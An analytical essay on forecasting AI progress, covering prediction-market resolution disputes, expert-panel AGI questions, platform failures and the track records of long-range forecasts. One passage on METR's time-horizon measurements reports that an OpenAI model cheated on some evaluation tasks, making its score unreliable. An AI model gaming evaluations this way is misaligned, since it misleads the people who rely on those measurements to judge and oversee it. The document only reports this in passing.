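Gebele and Matthes describe a system in which anyone can make a proposal, but ClearMarket lists the AGI contract as open only to approved proposers. UMA introduced this restriction in August 2025 to reduce careless proposals, but it doesn't change who votes. A dispute can take several days, during which traders' collateral stays locked.

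Voters on the losing side lose a small part of their tokens. This penalty encourages voters to study the evidence, but it also rewards them for predicting each other's votes, as in reciprocal scoring. A voter who thinks the answer is YES but expects most votes to go to NO has a reason to vote NO. Voters can also hold contracts on the question, and they may gain much more from a false ruling than they lose in tokens.

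A March 2025 dispute on Polymarket showed how concentrated UMA's votes can be. People had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. UMA's token holders voted YES although the two governments had not announced a final agreement. One large holder cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against users' expectations but refused refunds. The governments signed an agreement on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

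A much larger dispute was over the meaning of "suit." Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear one before July 2025, and trading passed $200 million. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. Others disagreed, citing the jacket's cut and the lack of a tie. After repeated challenges, UMA's final ruling in July was NO. The outfit was well photographed, so more evidence would not have settled the dispute. A contract on "general" intelligence is open to the same kind of dispute over wording.

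Astral Codex Ten reports that traders use the word "rulescuck" for someone whose otherwise prescient bet loses on a technicality. The risk of such losses changes who finds trading worthwhile. If a $1 contract has a 5% chance of resolving incorrectly in either direction, news that raises the event's probability by 20 points raises the contract's value by only 18 cents. But someone who knows nothing about AI and understands UMA's voters can profit from predicting the ruling.

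### Settling a question by panel majority

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's AGI question, asked in April and May 2026, leaves the ruling to a majority of the panel's own members. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation.
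- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People could easily misread the 2050 figure as an even chance of AGI by that year. Multiplying the medians suggests about a 40% chance of a majority by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the forecaster who gave the median probability may not have given the median date.

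The definition is also slightly inconsistent. A footnote to the same results describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could beat nine professionals in ten without beating the best one, so panelists who relied on the footnote would be using a higher standard.

A vote is a reasonable way to settle this question because nobody could test a system in every occupation. It also reduces the influence of individual mistakes. If each of 339 panelists had a 60% chance of judging correctly and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the panelists read much of the same research and may share ideas about which jobs matter, so their errors would not be independent, and a large panel would not correct a mistake they all make.

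Each panelist has one vote, so nobody can gain influence by buying tokens. But the organisers choose the panel, and by 2050 most of the current members may have left. If the organisers added more AI developers or more sceptics, the answer could change without any change in the technology. A published rule for replacing panelists could limit this influence. The panelists also both forecast the outcome and vote on it. If large prizes depended on their forecasts, some would have a reason to vote for the outcome they had predicted. Using separate groups for forecasting and voting would remove this conflict.

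A self-resolving market avoids the need for a ruling altogether, at the cost of never checking the forecasts against the event.

### When the operator or the benchmark disappears

Even a perfectly worded question needs someone to settle it and pay the winners. Intrade, whose prices Page and Clemen studied, stopped trading in March 2013 after discovering financial irregularities. It closed all open positions, so traders with contracts on distant events could no longer hold them until the outcome was known, however good their forecasts were. It also froze customers' money and later reported that it held about $700,000 less than it owed.

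Regulators can also end a market. In August 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission withdrew its permission for PredictIt, a political exchange, and told the exchange to close by 15 February 2023, although it already listed contracts on the 2024 election. A court later blocked the order, but by then traders had spent months not knowing whether their contracts would last until the vote.

Manifold kept operating but changed what its currency was worth. In 2024 it cut the charitable donation that a 100-unit payout could fund from one dollar to ten cents. Later that year it introduced a second currency that winners could exchange for cash, but it abandoned the experiment in 2025. Someone who bet in 2023 on a question that would resolve in 2030 could not have known what a correct forecast would earn.

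The sources used to settle questions also disappear. Some forecasting questions named Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best scores on AI benchmarks, as their source, but it shut down in July 2025. Some benchmarks remain available but stop being useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. Question writers can still base contracts on those tests, but scores this high leave little room to show whether the next model is better.

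Some institutions do last. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen, with instructions covering 200 years. Both funds survived, with Boston's growing to nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's to about $2 million. Their trustees had to protect money and make loans, which is easier than ruling on a disputed event. The Long Now Foundation was 21 years old when Gwern examined it in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Its finances looked sound, and Gwern found no complaints about its rulings, but few bets had finished by then. Other institutions close sooner. Oxford University shut Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, after 19 years.

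An operator with a 2% chance of failing each year has about a 10% chance of failing within five years and a 38% chance by the end of 2050. Suppose traders in the running example would lose everything if the operator failed. If savings earn 4%, a trader who thinks YES has a 10% chance would then pay at most 7.4 cents for YES and 66.9 cents for NO. They wouldn't want to buy NO until the YES price reached 33.1 cents, compared with 26.0 cents without the risk of failure. Interest paid by the same operator wouldn't fully correct this, because traders would lose the interest too if it failed.

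The mechanism determines what people can recover. In a parimutuel pool, the organiser can return everyone's stake if the money is still there. Bettors then lose only the interest and the chance to win, so the best forecasters get no reward.

Refunds are harder in an order book because contracts change hands. Suppose Ann buys YES for 10 cents and Ben buys the matching NO for 90 cents, and the exchange holds their dollar. Ann later sells her contract to Carol for 30 cents. If the exchange closes and refunds what the current holders paid, it owes Carol 30 cents and Ben 90 cents, or $1.20, but holds only a dollar. It can instead settle at the market price, but in a thin book the last trade might have been at 4 cents or at 35. Anyone who expects the closure also has a reason to move that price beforehand.

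Holding the collateral in an automated account on a blockchain protects it if the exchange goes bankrupt, but the account still can't pay out without a ruling on the outcome. If UMA's token lost most of its value, someone could cheaply buy enough votes to decide large markets.

An LMSR also depends on its sponsor's reserve. With *b* = $1,000 and an opening price of 10%, traders who push the price to 30% pay $251 for 1,350 YES contracts. If the answer is YES, they are owed $1,350. If the sponsor has gone bankrupt and set nothing aside, only the $251 they paid is available, or about 19 cents per contract. A sponsor can prevent this by depositing the maximum loss of $2,303 with an independent custodian at the start, though that ties up the money for five years.

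Forecasters in a poll have no stakes to lose, but they may never receive their prizes or scores. If the organiser has published the individual forecasts and the full rules, another organisation can take over the question and score it later. If it published only the combined figure, nobody can tell who forecast well, and the new organisation would have to start without track records.

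## Forecasting records on AI and on distant questions

Even organisers who keep every forecast have short track records on AI, because most of their long-range questions are still open. The best records cover forecasts made since 2019, most of which resolved within about three years. Evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from other subjects, mainly nuclear weapons and national borders.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

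The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. Its four stages encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

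AI advanced faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to the result that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
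| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these AI questions, but not necessarily because they knew more. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where progress was slow. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

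Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumed no change. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but a no-change rule would have missed all four AI results in the table.

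The near-zero correlation mentioned earlier between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risks is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and luck on the 38 questions would make any real relationship look weaker. Skill at short-term forecasting might therefore still matter for judging long-term risks.

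### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025. Tetlock and Karger describe its experts as people policymakers might consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so the organisers can compare the groups.

Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing. When a question asks for a quantity, they usually give a low, middle and high estimate. This lets the organisers measure two sources of variation that a single median would hide: each person's own uncertainty (about 49% of the total) and disagreement between people (about 51%).

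The panel can also show whether individuals change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so new members can't explain the change.

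Events have already overtaken, or nearly overtaken, several of the panel's forecasts:

| Question | Date of forecast | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 98% on the harder Tier 4 by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
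| METR's 80% time horizon | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Summer 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | An AI proof in September 2026 |

The coding result depends on very few problems, although it looks like four years of expected progress in a few weeks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points, so the panel's forecast for 2026 amounted to solving about two problems.

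METR's 80% time horizon requires a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. The highest figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the public expected 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and came within 25 minutes of the superforecasters' forecast.

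The panel's forecast may still match the official answer even if it underestimates the models' ability. In August, METR's page still listed the May result as its latest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. These are probably 50% horizons, so they aren't directly comparable with the panel's forecast. But if METR publishes no reliable 80% figure for the newer models by 31 December, the official answer could stay near 3 hours while the models' real ability is much greater.

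### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

LEAP had asked about such a proof a year earlier. If the Navier–Stokes result counts, the median forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60% receive Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. One event settles all three forecasts, so they aren't separate tests of the panel. The experts also disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

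The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises their written reasons, which help to explain the gap. Many high forecasters cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a problem later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but a different company published the proof. One low forecaster cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

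Other low forecasters had a procedural reason. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians, before a solution can win. A solution published in late 2026 therefore couldn't win the prize before late 2028. Many low forecasters thought this made a YES by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. The median of 10% therefore mixes their forecasts of the award with other people's forecasts of the proof.

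Metaculus had several similar questions. One required an AI to work independently and publish in a peer-reviewed journal, and Metaculus at one point showed a 27% chance of this happening before 2030. The panel's forecast was lower, at 20%, even though its condition was easier to meet.

Two larger groups on Metaculus also seem to have been less sceptical than the panel. One group's forecast was 58% on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, and the other's was 40% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Multiplying the two gives about a 23% chance of an AI solution by the end of 2027, compared with the panel's 10%. The 23% is probably a little too high, because the second question has no deadline and AI is more likely to be responsible for a later solution. The comparison also covers only one event and uses forecasts from different dates, so it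 can't show that open polls generally beat expert panels.

### Records of the platforms on AI

Metaculus analysed its record on AI in 2023, covering 64 yes/no questions and 88 questions about dates or quantities. On the yes/no questions, its simple median had a Brier score of 0.207 on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better. A formula that weights people by track record and extremizes scored 0.182, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Giving the correct answer a probability of 54.5% every time would also score 0.207. The median's weak score may reflect hard questions, since Metaculus calculated that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on a set like this.

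On dates and quantities, the simple median did slightly better than the formula, scoring 0.096 against 0.103. This score averages the Brier scores for every possible cut-off, and an evenly spread forecast would have scored 0.172. The Metaculus researchers noticed that the median was already overconfident on the worst-scoring questions, and extremizing made this worse. A formula that helps on yes/no questions may therefore not help when forecasting the date of an AI milestone.

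In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a separate set of Metaculus questions about AI, with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias, only because two opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and research publications. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators.

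About 70% of the forecasts were better than a guess that spread probability evenly across the possible outcomes. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that this comparison understates their accuracy, since even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two-thirds of the time. Forecasts were no less accurate on questions that resolved about two years after closing than on those that resolved within a year. However, 42 questions had no clear answer yet, and these probably include most of the questions with the longest horizons.

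Manifold's record is not specific to AI. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* finds that its prices overstate the chance of YES by about eight percentage points early in a market, six at the midpoint and one near the end. But a sponsor can't safely subtract eight points from an AI forecast, because the forecasters in the tournament and on LEAP underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

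For Kalshi and Polymarket, whose AI contracts are mostly short, there seems to be no published accuracy record for AI questions alone.

The platforms have rarely hosted the same AI question at the same time. The closest match is a pair of questions about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the middle of 2025. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* showed 0.8% and Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* showed 1%. No AI solved one in time, so both forecasts were good, but they were far too close to show which platform is better. Kalshi's contract on the leading coding model will allow another comparison on 31 December 2026, this time with an expert panel that forecast the same result.

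Outside AI, Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared superforecasters' predictions with Polymarket's prices on central bank decisions. The superforecasters had an average daily score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 (lower is better). The comparison uses 1,756 daily forecasts, but many of them concern the same meeting, so the number of independent tests is much smaller. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the superforecasters' predictions.

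### Forecasts scored after 25 years

A fair test of ten-year forecasting takes at least ten years. As Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes, most arguments on the subject therefore rely on a few famous successes or failures. One exception began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions and added some about national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last questions resolved in 2022.

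The table gives Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale. The fourth column shows the score from using the event's actual frequency as the forecast for every country, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Subject | Horizon | How often it happened | Score for stating that frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
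| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons but still contained useful information after 25 years. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, finds that the specialists' lead over other forecasters grew with the horizon, but specialists had no advantage on questions about borders. A sponsor therefore can't assume that experts will forecast better than others on a new subject such as AI.

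The nuclear results depend on only three events: India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998 and North Korea's in 2006. Pakistan's tests followed India's, so the three were not fully independent. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period calm. To give forecasters a reasonable chance, they chose subjects that change slowly, such as national borders, whereas AI benchmarks have changed much faster.

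In the study, averaging forecasts helped most at the 25-year horizon, where a simple average slightly outperformed a more sophisticated formula. The formula did better at 5 and 10 years, but it started from the true frequency of events, which nobody will know for AI.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
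|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far because no such attack has happened. But the two groups nearly agree about the next 75 years, so their records don't help us choose a long-term forecast. A single attack before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalizes forecasters more harshly for giving a very low probability to something that then happens.

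### Accuracy by horizon on public websites

Rethink Priorities studied a much larger collection of 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where anyone could record a prediction. The forecasts covered many subjects, and 1,369 of them resolved more than five years after they were made. Brier scores improved with time to resolution, from 0.162 for forecasts that resolved within a year to 0.140 for those that took over five.

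Good scores were easier to get on the more distant PredictionBook questions because a smaller share of the events happened, so those scores don't show that the distant future is easier to predict. A forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09 if 10% of the events happen, while one who always says 40% scores 0.24 if 40% happen. On Metaculus, where the study covered 798 yes/no questions, forecasts less than a year ahead scored 0.151 and longer ones scored about 0.168.

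On both sites, events happened less often than forecast, and the gap grew with the horizon. For PredictionBook forecasts more than five years ahead, Rethink Priorities fitted a correction that multiplies each probability by 0.86 and subtracts 11 percentage points. This turns 60% into 41% and 30% into 15%, but it would turn the 10% in the running example into an impossible −2%. Rethink Priorities warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

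Part of this bias may arise because the study measures the horizon from the forecast to the resolution. Suppose people correctly assign a 30% chance to each of 100 events that could happen at any time in the next ten years. About 30 will happen, 15 of them in the first five years. The other 70 questions resolve NO at the end of the ten years. Of the 85 questions that take more than five years to resolve, only 15, or 18%, resolve YES, so the forecasters seem to have overestimated the distant events even though their forecasts were correct. The 15 questions that resolve sooner all resolve YES, so the forecasters also seem to have badly underestimated the near events.

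### Early answers on AI questions

The same effect can distort a review of AI forecasts when only some of the questions have resolved. After three years, about nine of those 100 questions would have resolved YES and none would have resolved NO. The forecasters' Brier score on the resolved questions would be 0.49, compared with about 0.21 once all 100 had resolved. Anyone who judged the forecasters then would conclude that they had greatly underestimated the pace of change.

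LEAP's record has this problem because a forecast of slow progress can be proved wrong as soon as a new model appears, well before the deadline that a forecast of fast progress has to reach. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and nobody will know until then whether that was too high. Prieto's results suggest that measures of AI's wider effects may well fall short of expectations even while benchmark results exceed them. The table of overtaken results is therefore a biased sample of the panel's forecasts.

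Organisers can avoid this by grouping questions by their original deadline and scoring each group only after that deadline has passed. In the tournament, for example, AI reached the olympiad question's gold-medal level in July 2025, but many of the questions that could show excessive optimism about AI don't resolve until 2030. The tournament's three benchmark questions are less affected because they were about scores that could have turned out higher or lower than expected.

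### When many questions have one cause

Early answers can't explain all the surprises about AI. The tournament's four AI results were not independent, because better training methods and more computing power help models on every benchmark. Someone who underestimates the pace of AI will therefore be wrong about many questions at once. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply one in 500. If the four results always came together, the superforecasters' probabilities would allow up to a 2.3% chance of all four.

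A simple example shows how much this affects a track record. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast over the next five years and a 70% chance that it will be slow. Forecasters consider 20 capability thresholds. AI will pass each one with a probability of 80% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, so the correct forecast for each is 31%. These are the average Brier scores of three people who give the same answer to every question:

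| Forecast for every threshold | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 31% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The person who says 31% has the best expected score but will never come first. If progress is fast, AI passes about 16 of the 20 thresholds and the person who says 80% wins. If progress is slow, it passes about two and the person who says 10% wins. The Good Judgment Project's formula gave its best superforecaster 13 times the weight of a typical one. An organiser who did the same for the winner here would be rewarding a lucky guess about the overall pace of AI.

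Adding more questions of the same kind hardly improves an estimate of the average error. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, *n* questions provide only as much information about that average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 38 questions are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under five. Questions about different periods are more informative because the pace of AI can change between periods. Questions about subjects that depend less on that pace, such as regulation or public attitudes, are also more informative, although they test a different kind of knowledge.
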